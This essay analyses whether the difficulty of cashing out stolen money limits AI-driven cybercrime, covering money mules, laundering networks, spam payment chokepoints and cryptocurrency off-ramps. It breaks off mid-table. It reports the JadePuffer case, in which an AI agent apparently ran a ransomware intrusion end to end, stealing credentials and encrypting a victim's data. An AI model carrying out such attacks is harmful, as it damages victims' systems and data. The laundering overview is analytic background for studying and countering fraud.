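# Can the difficulty of cashing out limit AI-driven cybercrime?

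## How cybercrime turns stolen access into spendable money

Profit-driven cybercrime covers theft and fraud carried out over computer networks, such as hijacking a bank account, forging an invoice, or locking a company's files until it pays. A successful attack usually leaves the criminal with something they can't yet freely spend, such as a balance in a bank account under someone else's name, cryptocurrency that investigators can watch, or a list of card numbers. Cash-out is the step that turns these proceeds into money or goods the criminal can freely use. Laundering is the wider process of moving proceeds to hide their criminal origin, up to and including cash-out. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime describes it as the process that lets criminals enjoy their profits without putting the source at risk.

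In 2025, victims told the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) that they had lost $20.9 billion, 26 percent more than in 2024, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). The criminals had less than that to spend because banks froze some of the money, investigators seized some and helpers took a cut. How much less cannot be determined from victims' complaints. Two cases, one involving bank money and the other cryptocurrency, give an idea of where the difference goes.

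### A diverted bank transfer

In February 2025 a scammer posing as an employee of a City of Portland contractor got into a payment system and replaced the contractor's bank details with those of another account, which then received a payment meant for the contractor. Portland alerted law enforcement in March, and on April 16 the FBI seized $6,748,680 still in the receiving account. These are allegations from the forfeiture case described in the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Oregon's *United States Files Forfeiture Action to Recover $6.7 Million in Stolen Funds* (2025).

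The FBI reports that the account had already received more than $1.3 million from an elderly home buyer in Missouri, after a fraudulent email supplied false wire instructions for the purchase. The account's owner was also a victim, of an overpayment scammer who had told the owner to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. Investigators had the account frozen because of the Missouri payment. When Portland's money arrived, the receiving bank asked the sending bank about it, and the sending bank issued a recall. The two official versions differ on whether the recall or the seizure warrant recovered the money, but in both the money never left the first account it reached.

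The owner of that account was a money mule, a person whose bank or exchange account receives and passes on criminal money, whether or not the person knows it. Criminals want mules because "know your customer" (KYC) rules require financial firms to verify who opens and uses an account. A criminal who cannot safely open an account can use one whose owner passed the identity check with genuine documents. Banks also do transaction monitoring, which means watching payments for patterns that do not fit the customer and reporting suspicious ones to the authorities. In the Portland case, the receiving bank became alert to the fraud only after an earlier victim complained.

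A transfer like this can fail at several points. The sending bank can question the changed details or recall the payment, the receiving bank can freeze the account, and any bank further along can do the same until someone withdraws the money. Each additional transfer slows the process. A workers' union in Massachusetts lost $6.4 million in January 2023 to an email that appeared to come from its investment manager. Sun News Online reported that the money went through a string of accounts, some of them in Hong Kong, China, Singapore and Nigeria, and that investigators traced part of it to seven accounts in the United States. The Justice Department did not file for forfeiture until June 2024, about seventeen months after the theft, and eventually won forfeiture of about $5.3 million.

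An FBI team asks banks to freeze fraudulent transfers. In 2025 it tried to stop $1.16 billion across 3,900 incidents and froze $679 million, or 58 percent. That rate covers only the cases the team took on, so it is weak evidence about bank fraud in general. Business email compromise alone, in which a fake or hijacked email redirects a company's payment, cost victims $3.0 billion that year.

### Reversible and irreversible payments

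Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, argue that a criminal who controls a victim's account still needs a mule because banks require more than a password for irreversible payments. This requirement protects banks from false refund claims. A US rule known as Regulation E limits a consumer's loss from an unauthorized electronic transfer to $50, and most banks waive even that. If a password were enough to send money irreversibly and without a trace, any customer could send her savings to an account she secretly controlled, report a theft and collect the refund. Banks can therefore promise refunds only where they can reverse the transfer or establish afterwards who made it. For irreversible payments, they require stronger proof, such as a card and PIN used in front of a camera, or identity papers and a signature at a counter.

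A thief with only a password can therefore make only transfers that the bank can undo, and loses the money once the victim complains. The two researchers, who worked at Microsoft, write that mules "accept bad transfers and initiate good ones." The mule receives the reversible payment and sends an irreversible one, in person and under the mule's own name.

In their worked example, a thief sends $9,000 from a victim's account to a mule, who keeps $900 as commission and forwards $8,100 to the thief. Once the fraud is noticed, the bank refunds the victim and takes the $9,000 back from the mule. The victim ends up with no loss, while the mule has lost the $8,100 that the thief still has, so on this account the thief has really robbed the mule. If the mule cannot pay, a bank is left with the debt.

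Florêncio and Herley wrote about US consumer accounts in 2011 and did not claim that their conclusions held elsewhere. Regulation E does not protect businesses, for instance, although they found that banks had reversed large thefts from businesses too, including $1.8 million of the $2 million taken from one title company. Their principle has held up better than their figures. A stolen payment is worth little to a thief until nobody can reverse it, at which point it is worth close to its face value.

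Most cryptocurrency payments are irreversible from the start. They are recorded on a blockchain, a shared public ledger with no central operator that could refund a victim. A criminal who persuades or forces a victim to pay in cryptocurrency therefore does not need a mule to keep the payment from being reversed, but may still need one later to turn the coins into ordinary money.

### A theft of cryptocurrency

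On or about October 29, 2026, hackers took more than $6 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. An exchange holds customers' cryptocurrency and trades it for other coins or ordinary money. The FBI blamed a North Korean group known as TraderTraitor (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*).

The most effective response came from the issuers of stablecoins. A stablecoin is a token meant to hold the value of a currency, usually the dollar, and the company that issues it can often block an address from moving its tokens. According to *It's always North Korea* (White, 2026), about $2.4 billion of the stolen funds was in two such coins, and their issuers froze it soon after the attack. White explains that the effect of a freeze depends on who imposes it. A stablecoin issuer can sometimes destroy the frozen tokens and create new ones for the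 victim. An exchange that receives stolen coins holds them itself, so it can usually return them. The operators of decentralized services, which run on software without a company in charge of customers' funds, can at best leave the coins where neither thief nor victim can reach them, which prevents cash-out but does not repay the victim.

The thieves converted the stolen assets mainly into ether, a large cryptocurrency with no issuer that could freeze it. Elliptic, which sells blockchain tracing, counted some 40,000 transactions within days, across 11 blockchains and about 12,000 wallets, which hold the keys that control coins at an address on the ledger. Elliptic's co-founder Tom Robinson thought the thieves had used programmed automation under human oversight, not an AI agent, which is an AI system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks using software tools.

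*Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) quotes a Justice Department statement that the thieves were still sending funds through bridges, mixers and exchanges as of November 12. A bridge moves value from one blockchain to another, so anyone following the money has to continue tracing it on a different ledger. A mixer pools many users' coins to hide which payment came from whom. Both have lawful users, and in the United States a mixer that takes custody of customers' funds may have to register, keep records and report suspicious activity, according to Digital Watch's *Crypto mixers gain recognition in US Treasury assessment*.

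It is less clear who moved the stolen funds. Michael Barnhart, who tracks North Korean hackers at the security company DTEX, told Greig that TraderTraitor hands stolen funds almost immediately to Chinese launderers for a lump sum or a percentage, and that the launderers then bear the risk that the funds will be frozen. The Justice Department, in its statement, described the TraderTraitor hackers themselves as still laundering. If Barnhart is right, the hackers cash out early and at a discount, and much of the later activity on the ledger is the launderers trying to recover what they paid.

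Criminals still have to turn their cryptocurrency into ordinary money through an off-ramp, such as an exchange or an over-the-counter (OTC) broker, who trades directly with customers instead of through an exchange's open market. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets anti-laundering standards, found that criminals favor brokers who operate without a license or ignore their duties. FATF's *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026) adds that these brokers typically want stablecoins, which draws launderers back toward tokens that an issuer can freeze. Criminals also find launderers through guarantee markets, which are online marketplaces, often on the messaging service Telegram, that hold deposits so that the two sides can trade without trusting each other.

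By November 23, US authorities had helped to freeze, seize or return more than $2.9 billion, according to the Justice Department's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026). That is a little under half of the amount stolen. North Korea does not necessarily have the other half to spend, because coins still being moved can be frozen and everyone who handles them expects to be paid.

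### Placement, layering and integration

Textbooks divide laundering into three stages. Placement brings criminal proceeds into the financial system, layering moves them through a series of transactions to obscure their origin, and integration returns them to the criminal as apparently lawful wealth. This model fits drug cash best, but the UNODC warns that even there the stages can merge, repeat or drop out. In its example, mules deposit a dealer's cash in small amounts and then transfer it to a shell company as payment for services, which combines placement and layering.

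Cybercrime mostly skips placement, the step of putting cash into the financial system. Portland's $6.7 million was in the banking system before the crime and stayed there, and the Binance coins were on public ledgers throughout. The hard part is separating the money from the record of where it has been, which for bank money can mean withdrawing cash. El Khoury (2025), a lawyer at the International Monetary Fund, notes in the essay *Fighting Tech-Fueled Crime* that launderers still depend on banks, informal money changers and cash couriers alongside newer tools.

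Layering changes more, because anyone can see every transfer on a blockchain but the transfers carry no names, whereas a bank knows who holds each account and shows its records to very few people. Outsiders could count Elliptic's 40,000 transactions as they happened, which they could not have done with a chain of bank accounts. But an address is only a string of characters, and anyone can create thousands of them. Many are in unhosted wallets, where the user alone controls the keys, and transfers between two such wallets involve no firm with a duty to check identities.

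Investigators can usually put names to coins at the off-ramp, when the coins reach a business that has to know its customers. The FATF describes a cryptocurrency firm operating in France that noticed customers rapidly converting online casino winnings into stablecoins and then into money in several bank accounts. The gambling did not match what the firm knew about these customers, and it reported them to France's financial intelligence unit. Investigators who trace coins across a ledger hope the coins will reach a firm that does the same.

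Some proceeds never reach an off-ramp, a service that converts cryptocurrency into ordinary money. According to a multinational sanctions-monitoring team cited by the FATF, North Korean entities have used stablecoins directly in sales of military equipment and of copper for munitions. Such trades can turn stablecoins into goods without involving a bank or exchange.

### The form in which the money arrives

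In both cases, the outcome depended on what the criminal held when the attack succeeded. The table sorts common crimes by what the criminal holds at that point and gives the 2025 losses that victims reported to the FBI.

| Form of the first proceeds | Typical crimes and reported losses | What stands between the criminal and spending |
|---|---|---|
| Bank money | Business email compromise ($3.0 billion); account takeover ($360 million) | Recalls and freezes, until the money leaves the banks that can act on them |
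| Cryptocurrency | Cryptocurrency investment scams ($7.2 billion); ransomware ($32 million); thefts from exchanges | Freezes by issuers and exchanges; identity checks at the off-ramp |
| Goods or card credit | Card and check fraud ($283 million); scams in which couriers collect gold or cash ($312 million) | Blocked cards; the need to collect goods and resell them |

The figure for ransomware, which locks a victim's computers or files until the victim pays, is far too low. The FBI says that its total normally leaves out lost business and repairs, and that some victims report no amount at all. The rows also overlap. A victim of an investment scam may wire money from a bank to buy the coins that the scammer wants, which gives the bank one chance to stop the payment before it becomes irreversible. Account takeover can scatter money to 50 or more recipient accounts at once, so a single break-in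 may use up many mules. Stolen data doesn't fit any of the rows until someone buys it or pays to keep it private.

Complaints involving cryptocurrency accounted for $11.4 billion in losses, more than half of all reported losses. Much of the money lost to cybercrime therefore starts out in a form that no bank can recall, though an issuer or exchange may still be able to freeze it.

### The question and three answers

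The FBI classified 22,364 complaints from 2025, with losses of $893 million, as involving AI. AI could let criminals attack more victims at lower cost, but it is unclear whether the money they can spend would grow at the same rate, or whether it would be limited by the accounts, launderers and services for converting cryptocurrency to cash that they rely on.

One view is that cashing out limits how much criminals take home, because mules, launderers and off-ramps can handle only so much money, and further attacks then add little. A second view is that laundering capacity grows with demand. Laundering capacity is the value that available launderers and accounts can move in a given time at a given fee. A third view is that AI opens ways to profit that need less laundering.

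## The view that cash-out sets the ceiling

People who think that cash-out limits cybercrime argue that attacks are easier to scale up than cash-out. A program that sends a thousand fraudulent emails can send a million at little extra cost, and AI makes it possible to scale up work that used to need a skilled person, such as breaking into a network or keeping up a conversation with a victim. Cash-out relies on bank accounts in real people's names, brokers willing to accept suspicious coins, and helpers whom criminals have to recruit and manage. The hundredth of these is about as expensive to find as the first. If criminals can already steal more than they can cash out, better attacks won't increase the amount they can use.

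The conclusion needs two further premises. The first is that almost all proceeds pass through this network, because the limit does not apply to crimes that bypass it. The second is that the network does not grow much when criminals want to send more money through it.

### A simple model of the limit

Let A be the value that attackers can take from victims in a month, C the value that the cash-out network can pass in that month, and k the share lost to fees and seizures. Spendable income is then

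(1 − k) × min(A, C)

where min(A, C) is the smaller of the two amounts.

Suppose a gang has 200 mule accounts, each of which can pass $20,000 a month, so C is $4 million. If the mules keep 10 percent and nobody seizes anything, k is 0.1. The gang keeps $1.8 million a month when it can take $2 million, and $3.6 million when it can take $4 million or more. Raising A from $10 million to $100 million therefore adds nothing, while 50 more mule accounts would add $900,000 a month. A gang in this position gains more from recruiting mules than from increasing its attacks.

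Whether thieves can keep stolen money they can't yet cash out depends on its form. Banks can recall a stolen transfer, so a thief with no account ready soon loses it. A thief can leave stolen cryptocurrency in a wallet, where it builds up, and may cash it out later unless someone freezes it first.

C and k are easy to confuse. Suppose banks stop 95 of every 100 fraudulent transfers. Cash-out is then very inefficient, but a criminal who attempts ten times as many transfers still ends up with ten times as much money, provided that the failures do not use up mule accounts. A proportional loss lowers income at every level of attack without capping it. To establish a ceiling, the evidence has to show a limit on the total amount that can be cashed out, not only that cashing out is difficult or expensive.

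A network at its limit should leave traces, although each of them could have another cause.

| Sign that C is binding | Why it would appear | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Backlogs of unlaundered proceeds | Criminals take money faster than they can pass it on | Thieves are waiting for investigators to lose interest |
| Rising laundering fees | Criminals bid against each other for scarce accounts | Launderers want more pay for riskier work |
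| Flat takings despite more attacks | The extra proceeds have no way out | Victims refuse to pay, or the new attacks hit poorer targets |
| Stolen credentials selling far below face value | Buyers lack the mules to use them | Sellers cheat, or most attempts to use them fail |

Fees are most informative when compared with the amount laundered. If fees rise while that amount stays level, the laundering network is probably at capacity, but if both rise, launderers are adding capacity at higher fees.

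### Mules and the price of a stolen password

Microsoft researchers Florêncio and Herley argued in *Phishing and Money Mules* (2010) that the size of online bank fraud depends on how many mules criminals can recruit and how much each can send. In their view, the number of stolen credentials, such as usernames and passwords, hardly matters as long as there are more than the mules can use.

Florêncio and Herley supported this by comparing targets. In 2007, 40 percent of phishing sites, which are fake pages that collect passwords, targeted PayPal. The four largest US financial firms by assets under management, among them Fidelity and Vanguard, together drew less than 1 percent of phishing attacks. Fidelity's login was no harder to steal, since customers used only a username and password, while PayPal offered its customers a second form of proof. Florêncio and Herley thought the difference was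 how easily thieves could get the money out. People use PayPal to send money to strangers, whereas money saved at Fidelity is rarely moved. Thieves may also have chosen PayPal because so many people expected emails from it, but the pattern does suggest that they consider how to get the money out when choosing targets.

They also explained why one mule can move only a limited amount of money. When a bank lets a customer send money irreversibly while the payment that funded the transfer can still be reversed, the bank is in effect making a loan. Typical mules have low incomes and could not repay it, so the bank has good reason to ask where the money came from, and its questions shorten the account's useful life.

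*Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, by Florêncio and Herley, compares figures for stolen passwords with figures for mules. Researchers who took over a single botnet, a network of hijacked computers, found 8,310 banking passwords in ten days, a rate of about 303,000 a year. The journalist Brian Krebs, who said he had interviewed more than 150 mules, reported that most handled one transfer and that each was worth slightly less than $10,000 to the gang. At one transfer per mule, draining the accounts exposed by that one botnet would have taken about 300,000 mules a year. The networking company Cisco suggested that stolen credentials might outnumber available mule capacity by as much as 10,000 to 1.

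Florêncio and Herley compared the stock of stolen passwords to a large lake that drains through a narrow pipe of money mules. They argued that if mules are the limit, replacing passwords with something safer might not reduce fraud at all. By the same reasoning, an AI system that steals passwords faster would add to the stock without increasing the amount of money that mules can move.

None of this work directly measured how much money criminals can cash out. The figure for what a mule is worth comes from one journalist's interviews, and Cisco offered its ratio as a guess at the upper limit. The amount that reaches a single account also varies. The $6.7 million stolen from Portland went to one mule account, although the thieves never got it out.

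Their other evidence was the price of stolen credentials. Sellers on underground markets had asked $500 for credentials to accounts with a face value of $10 million. The security company Symantec had counted stolen accounts, which it valued at $5.3 billion, on offer for a total of $163 million. Florêncio and Herley took 5 percent of face value as a loose upper bound on asking prices. At that price, the person who steals the password gets 5 percent of the value and whoever empties the account gets 95 percent. They concluded that emptying the account must be the hard part, because a password thief who could do it would not give up so much.

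Herley and Florêncio had explained low prices differently a year before they blamed the mule shortage. In *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (2009), they argued that cheating had ruined the open chat channels where criminals advertised. They applied the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons" model, in which sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not.

In the model, quality, q, ranges evenly from 0 to 1. A seller will accept any price above q, and a buyer who could see the quality would pay up to 1.5q, so every item could be traded to the benefit of both sides. But the buyer can't see the quality. At a price p, only sellers whose goods have a quality below p will offer them, so the average quality on offer is p/2. A buyer will pay at most 1.5 times that, or 0.75p, which is less than the asking price whatever p is, so no trade takes place.

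Stolen credentials fit the model well. A buyer cannot check the account balance before paying, and does not know whether the seller has sold the same password to ten other people or has anything to sell at all. In this model, criminals who know and trust each other deal privately, which leaves the open channels with newcomers, cheats and goods that are "easy to acquire, but hard to monetize."

The two explanations are compatible. In 2010 Florêncio and Herley noted that cheating lowers the market price of a password without making it worth less to someone who can use it, and they attributed its low value even to that person to the mule shortage. But a high failure rate would also explain the low value. Suppose a buyer pays mules 10 percent and succeeds with one account in eighteen. The buyer can expect 0.9 ÷ 18, or 5 percent, of face value for each password, even with no shortage of mules.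 In the model this is a high k, and stealing more passwords would still be profitable.

Prices among criminals who trust each other would be better evidence, because cheating would distort them less. Florêncio and Herley had only advertisements, and knew of no published account of anyone observing a completed sale. Herley (2012), in *Everything You Know About Password-Stealing Is Wrong*, nevertheless called stealing credentials "a terrible business opportunity." That may well have been right for an individual thief, whether the cause was scarce mules, vigilant banks or dishonest sellers, but cash-out would set a ceiling only if the cause was scarce mules.

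### The banks behind spam

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues studied spam that advertised medicines, replica luxury goods and counterfeit software, and tried to identify every business the sellers depended on. Between August and October 2010 they collected nearly a billion links from spam, visited the sites, and recorded who had registered the web addresses and who hosted the pages. They then bought goods from the sellers to find out which banks took the money.

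They obtained payment details for 76 purchases, which led to only 13 banks. Three banks handled the payments for more than 95 percent of the goods, weighted by the amount of spam advertising each seller.

Payment was a chokepoint, a stage where pressure affects the whole trade because the providers are few and hard to replace. Like the banks, other parts of the business were concentrated. More than 80 percent of the spam led to sites at 100 internet addresses, and one Russian company had registered almost 40 percent of the domain names. But a spammer could buy a new domain name for less than a dollar and rent a new server on demand. To replace a merchant account, which lets a business accept card payments, a seller had to satisfy a bank, a card network and usually a payment processor. Levchenko and colleagues could not find a processor that would provide one in less than five days.

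The team kept buying for another four months. Many sellers still used the same bank at the end. Most of those that switched had moved to another bank the team had already identified, while three medicine sellers had moved to the only new bank that appeared. The team proposed that American card issuers refuse certain payments to banks that served spammers. Investigators could update such a blacklist with a few test purchases, faster than sellers could open new accounts.

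*95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011), an article in the security publication Virus Bulletin, welcomed the research but warned that closing the three banks would not end spam, because spammers had recovered from major setbacks before and much spam did not sell goods directly.

Selling pills by spam also differs from theft in ways that help the defender. Customers wanted to pay by card, so sellers had to keep accounts open at ordinary banks, and anyone could find those accounts by placing an order. A thief needs a mule account only long enough to move the money, and nobody can find it by placing an order. We therefore can't assume that mule accounts are concentrated at a few banks, as Levchenko and colleagues found the spam sellers' accounts were.

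### What happened when merchant accounts closed

From November 2011, brand owners put pressure on the payment system by placing undercover orders, identifying the merchant accounts that received the payments, and complaining to the card networks, which could fine the banks responsible. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the spam study, used these complaints as a natural experiment in *Priceless* (2012).

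They followed 40 affiliate programs, which run online shops and pay spammers a commission on sales. Twenty-five sold medicines and 15 sold counterfeit software. The team attempted 676 orders over about two years. For the 429 that went through, they used the card records to identify the bank and account behind each order. They also had details of about 170 complaints, so they could compare accounts that drew a complaint with accounts that fell out of use for other reasons. The table shows what happened when the team next tried to buy from the same program, with the number of accounts in brackets.

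| Next purchase after an account fell out of use | Medicines, no complaint (141) | Medicines, complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, complaint (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Different bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| No purchase succeeded | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

Complaints made the pharmacies change banks but did not make them more likely to stop taking payments. The share of pharmacies with no successful purchase was slightly lower after a complaint than without one. Among software sellers, that share was twice as high after a complaint as without one. The software figures rest on 16 accounts, but they are consistent with what the sellers told each other. A participant in a Russian-language forum wrote, "The sun is setting on the OEM era," using the trade's term for counterfeit software. One program told its spammers that its bank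 had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another.

McCoy and colleagues attribute the difference to persistence. One large software maker had complained about every program and pursued each new account, so any bank that accepted such a client could expect trouble almost immediately. Complaints about the pharmacies covered a smaller share of their trade, which was also larger, more sophisticated and more profitable.

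Persistence matters because closing an account removes capacity only until the seller replaces it. A seller whose accounts last 30 days and take five days to replace can still trade six days in seven, and one with spare accounts at other banks need not stop at all. At least one pharmacy program kept accounts at several banks at once.

The pressure still hurt the pharmacies. Banks that took on risky merchants commonly held back 10 percent of their revenue for three to six months to cover refunds, and a program that lost its account could lose that money too, in many cases more than $1 million. Some programs began to screen out customers who might be investigators, which also drove away real ones. One spammer complained that only about 10 percent of orders were being completed. Other programs disguised what they were selling. About 90 percent of the pharmacy payments carried the correct business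 category in 2010, but by the last two months of the study about 70 percent carried a false one. McCoy's later talk, *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing*, described payment processors that shared blacklists of suspected test buyers, so by then programs could get screening as a service.

In the model's terms, pressure on the pharmacies reduced C for a while and raised k for longer. Pressure on the software sellers brought C close to zero, because closures came faster than replacements and covered nearly the whole trade. This is the best evidence that a payment bottleneck can stop an online criminal business, and it shows how much effort that takes.

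The results predate the widespread use of cryptocurrency in cybercrime. Some of the distressed software sellers tried to take payment in Bitcoin but failed because their customers had an easier way to pay elsewhere. Ransomware victims don't have that choice, and cryptocurrency is now involved in more than half of the losses reported to the FBI.

### The Fraudster's Trilemma

In *Combating Organized Platform Abuse*, He and Loh (2026), who work on fraud prevention at the Southeast Asian ride and payments company Grab, turn the contrast between cheap attacks and costly cash-out into a general rule. Under their "Fraudster's Trilemma", an organized group cannot have scale, low cost and dispersed cash-out all at once. Scale includes speed, because the group has to get its money out before the platform notices.

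Each fake customer account becomes cheaper as the group makes more of them, because the same scripts and devices can run them all. Accounts that receive money don't get cheaper, because each needs its own identity check or its own recruited helper. A group that wants to stay large and keep its costs low therefore has to reuse a few receiving accounts instead of spreading the money among many. He and Loh present this as a formal version of what Levchenko and colleagues found in the spam trade.

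They looked for the pattern in two frauds at Grab in 2025. In the first, thousands of fake passenger accounts used promotional discounts on sham trips, and colluding drivers, numbering in the low hundreds, collected the money. Only about 16 percent of the accounts that used a discount were fraudulent, so discount use alone was a poor warning sign. He and Loh instead scored each driver by how far the driver's share of discounted trips exceeded the platform's average, giving more weight to drivers with many trips. On the day they examined, 91 percent of the accounts connected to the highest-scoring drivers were fraudulent, and these accounts included more than 99 percent of the known fraudsters.

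In the second fraud, a group used stolen cards to add money to fake accounts and spent it with fewer than ten colluding merchants. The method used signs of device tampering to identify seven merchants. Their customers included all 81 known fraudulent accounts that showed such signs, but those 81 were only 56 percent of the known fraudulent accounts. The police list of offenders was badly incomplete, so He and Loh later checked a random 20 of the other flagged accounts and found that Grab had deactivated all of them.

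Both frauds used many accounts but few receivers, as the trilemma predicts. But the detection method He and Loh tested finds only frauds with this pattern, and they accept that it would do worse against a group able to spread its cash-out across more receivers. They do not report what the groups earned, or whether a shortage of drivers and merchants limited them. Grab first brought the discount fraud under control by pausing promotions, which reduced what the group could take but did not affect its means of cashing out.

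He and Loh also say where the trilemma should weaken. It assumes that the cost of each exit does not fall as the group adds more exits. Cryptocurrency off-ramps with lax controls and automated resale of digital goods could both break that assumption, because they let a criminal move more value without a new identity check each time. Because so much cybercrime now pays out in cryptocurrency, these exceptions may cover more money than the cases where the trilemma holds.

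### An AI attack that could not collect

TRM Labs, which sells blockchain tracing, also argues in *The 2026 AI-in-Crime Adoption Index* (August 2026) that the "real bottleneck" is the off-ramp, together with the identity checks and mule networks around it. The company reasons that AI has little to add to moving coins between blockchains and through mixers, because software already automates this. The AI services it has seen near cash-out target identity checks, which suggests to TRM that criminals find this step the hardest.

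The inference is plausible, since criminals have no reason to pay for help with an easy step. But it concerns only how difficult cashing out is, and TRM doesn't estimate how much money can pass through the off-ramps. TRM also has a commercial interest in the answer, because investigators use its software to monitor the off-ramps.

TRM also draws on the JadePuffer case. In July 2026, the cloud security company Sysdig disclosed what it calls the first documented case of ransomware run from end to end by an AI agent, and it named the operator JadePuffer. The agent got in through a flaw in an internet-facing application, stole credentials, moved through the victim's systems and encrypted data. No human directed the technical work.

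The victim could not have paid the ransom, because the Bitcoin address in the note was a standard example from developers' documentation, according to the news site Forkast. Sysdig thought the agent had probably reproduced the address from its training data, although the operator might have left it as a placeholder. TRM concluded that running an attack autonomously and making money from it "remain separate problems," and that JadePuffer had solved only the first.

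This is weaker support for a ceiling than it seems. The operation failed because of a mistake in collecting the ransom, before it needed mules, brokers or exchange accounts. Anyone can create a working Bitcoin address in seconds for free, so a more careful operator or a better agent would not repeat the mistake. An AI-run operation that collected large ransoms and then could not spend them would be a proper test.

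JadePuffer does illustrate a limit of the model. The victim's data was encrypted whether or not anyone could collect payment, so a cap on criminal income does not by itself limit the damage. Such a cap would limit damage only if attackers who could not get paid stopped attacking, and they have less reason to stop when an attack costs almost nothing.

### Whether capacity is fixed

The argument's weakest premise is that C is fixed. This is reasonable over a week, because a gang cannot recruit and test a hundred new mules overnight. Over a year, the gang can raise C by offering better pay, recruiting in other countries or turning to professional launderers.

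Suppose the invented gang has far more stolen money than its 200 accounts can pass. It pays mules 10 percent and keeps $3.6 million a month. If it doubles the commission to 20 percent for everyone, it needs 225 accounts to keep the same amount (225 × $20,000 × 0.8). If the better pay attracts only ten new mules, the gang's income falls to $3.36 million, so it will go back to the old rate and the ceiling holds. If it attracts a hundred, income rises to $4.8 million. The ceiling has then become a cost, because the gang can cash out more but pays more for each dollar.

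Cheaper attacks make the higher commission easier to afford. A criminal who spends 50 cents to steal each dollar can pay launderers at most 50 cents of it without losing money. If AI cuts that expense to 5 cents, the criminal could pay them up to 95 cents. Attackers can use the money they save on stealing to pay for cash-out, so A and C are not independent, although the simple formula assumes they are.

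If capacity still did not grow, attackers would bid against each other for it, pushing up fees while volumes stayed level. Most of the gain would go to the launderers. Florêncio and Herley inferred that whoever empties an account gets a 95 percent share, which is roughly what such bidding would produce, but they inferred it from asking prices in a market full of cheats.

The founding studies contain hints that cash-out capacity can expand, but also that it is limited. The pharmacies found new banks after most complaints, which suggests that capacity recovers as long as the trade is profitable enough to pay for it. He and Loh write that the unit cost of an exit may rise with demand, which would mean that more exits are available to those who will pay. The software sellers, however, could find few banks willing to keep them at any price.

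Unwitting mules, as Florêncio and Herley describe them, believe that they have found a job working from home, so a higher commission might only make the offer look more suspicious. Their number depends on how many people recruiters can reach and persuade. Scammers find victims the same way, so if AI makes reaching and persuading people cheaper, it could bring in more mules as well as more victims. The studies of mules and merchant accounts did not measure how much cash-out capacity a higher fee or a better recruiting message adds.

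## The view that laundering capacity grows with demand

A gang that recruits its own mules may soon run short of them, but it can also hire professional launderers. These professionals make crime more lucrative through "expertise and economies of scale," according to the U.S. Treasury's *2026 National Money Laundering Risk Assessment* (2026). They work for drug traffickers, people smugglers and fraudsters, and can reuse the accounts, couriers and foreign contacts they set up for one client when they serve the next. On this view, laundering is a service industry. When clients have more money to move and will pay to move it, existing launderers expand and new ones enter. The value that the cash-out network can pass in a month (C) then rises with the value that attackers can take (A).

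How far C rises depends on the elasticity of supply, which is the percentage by which capacity grows when the fee rises by 1 percent. If f is the fee and e is the elasticity, then

C = C₀ × (f / f₀)^e

where C₀ and f₀ are the capacity and fee at the start. If e is 0, no fee will buy more capacity and the ceiling holds. Suppose instead that e is 2 and that launderers start out charging 5 percent. Eight times the capacity would then require a fee about 2.8 times as high, or 14 percent, and the client would keep 86 cents of each dollar instead of 95. When fees start low, criminals can afford to see them multiply.

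Laundering capacity can also grow for reasons unrelated to what criminals pay. If launderers find a cheaper way to work, or another group of customers who want what they have, they can handle more money while charging less. Either change would undermine the idea that capacity has a fixed limit. But only growth that follows higher fees gives reason to expect a surge in AI-driven theft to bring in more launderers.

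### Chinese-language laundering networks

The main evidence for this view is the rise of Chinese-language laundering networks. The Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Money Laundering Networks* (2026) traces US government reports about them to 2017, when the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) described one that several Mexican drug groups had used. By 2024 the Treasury ranked them among the world's key professional launderers. The official term refers to networks with links to China and does not appear to imply that the Chinese government is involved.

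In an August advisory, FinCEN (2025), the Treasury bureau that collects banks' reports of suspicious activity, described the networks as having no strict hierarchy. Members keep their tasks separate and rely on personal trust. Brokers arrange the deals, couriers carry cash and mules deposit it. The networks often recruit from Chinese communities abroad, and in the United States increasingly from students whose visas restrict paid work. Some of these recruits do not understand that the work is illegal. The networks still depend on finding people, as a gang's own mule operation does, but a broker can use the same people for many clients and work with brokers in other countries.

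Launderers who deal in cryptocurrency divide the work further. Chainalysis, which sells blockchain tracing, sorted their advertisements into six kinds of service in an analysis that Asia Times republished. Some vendors rent accounts from people willing to lend their names, and others run teams of mules, act as informal brokers, sell openly tainted coins, offer gambling services, or mix or swap coins. Chainalysis measured how long each kind took to handle its first $1 billion, counting from the first payment to an address it knew of. Sellers of tainted coins took 236 days, account renters 843, and mule teams 1,277. The gambling services had not reached that amount. Vendors who can automate their work generally process transfers more consistently than those who need a person for each one.

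Many of these vendors find clients through guarantee markets. The markets hold deposits, settle disputes and publish ratings, which lets a launderer without a reputation enter the trade. The markets are also replaceable to some extent, since most vendors advertise on several. Chainalysis found that vendors on Huione, one of the two largest markets, continued operating elsewhere after Telegram removed some of Huione's accounts.

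### What the totals count

Chainalysis estimates that criminals laundered over $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, up from $10 billion in 2020. Chinese-language networks took in $16.1 billion of the 2025 total, about a fifth, through 1,799 active wallets. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) gives that fifth as a share of the past five years, but Chainalysis's own text gives it for 2025.

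Another figure in circulation, $158 billion, comes from TRM Labs' *2026 Crypto Crime Report* (2026). TRM added the value stolen in cryptocurrency hacks to the value received at addresses it had linked to illicit entities. It deliberately excluded subsequent laundering, so the total is not an estimate of laundering. Almost half of it, $72 billion, is turnover in A7A5, a stablecoin that tracks the Russian ruble. TRM notes that this turnover includes economic activity aligned with the Russian state as well as sanctions evasion. Without A7A5, the total is $86 billion, which happens to be close to Chainalysis's $82 billion, although the two firms measured different things.

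| 2025 figure | Firm | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Over $82 billion | Chainalysis | Cryptocurrency laundering through services the firm has identified, without guarantee markets |
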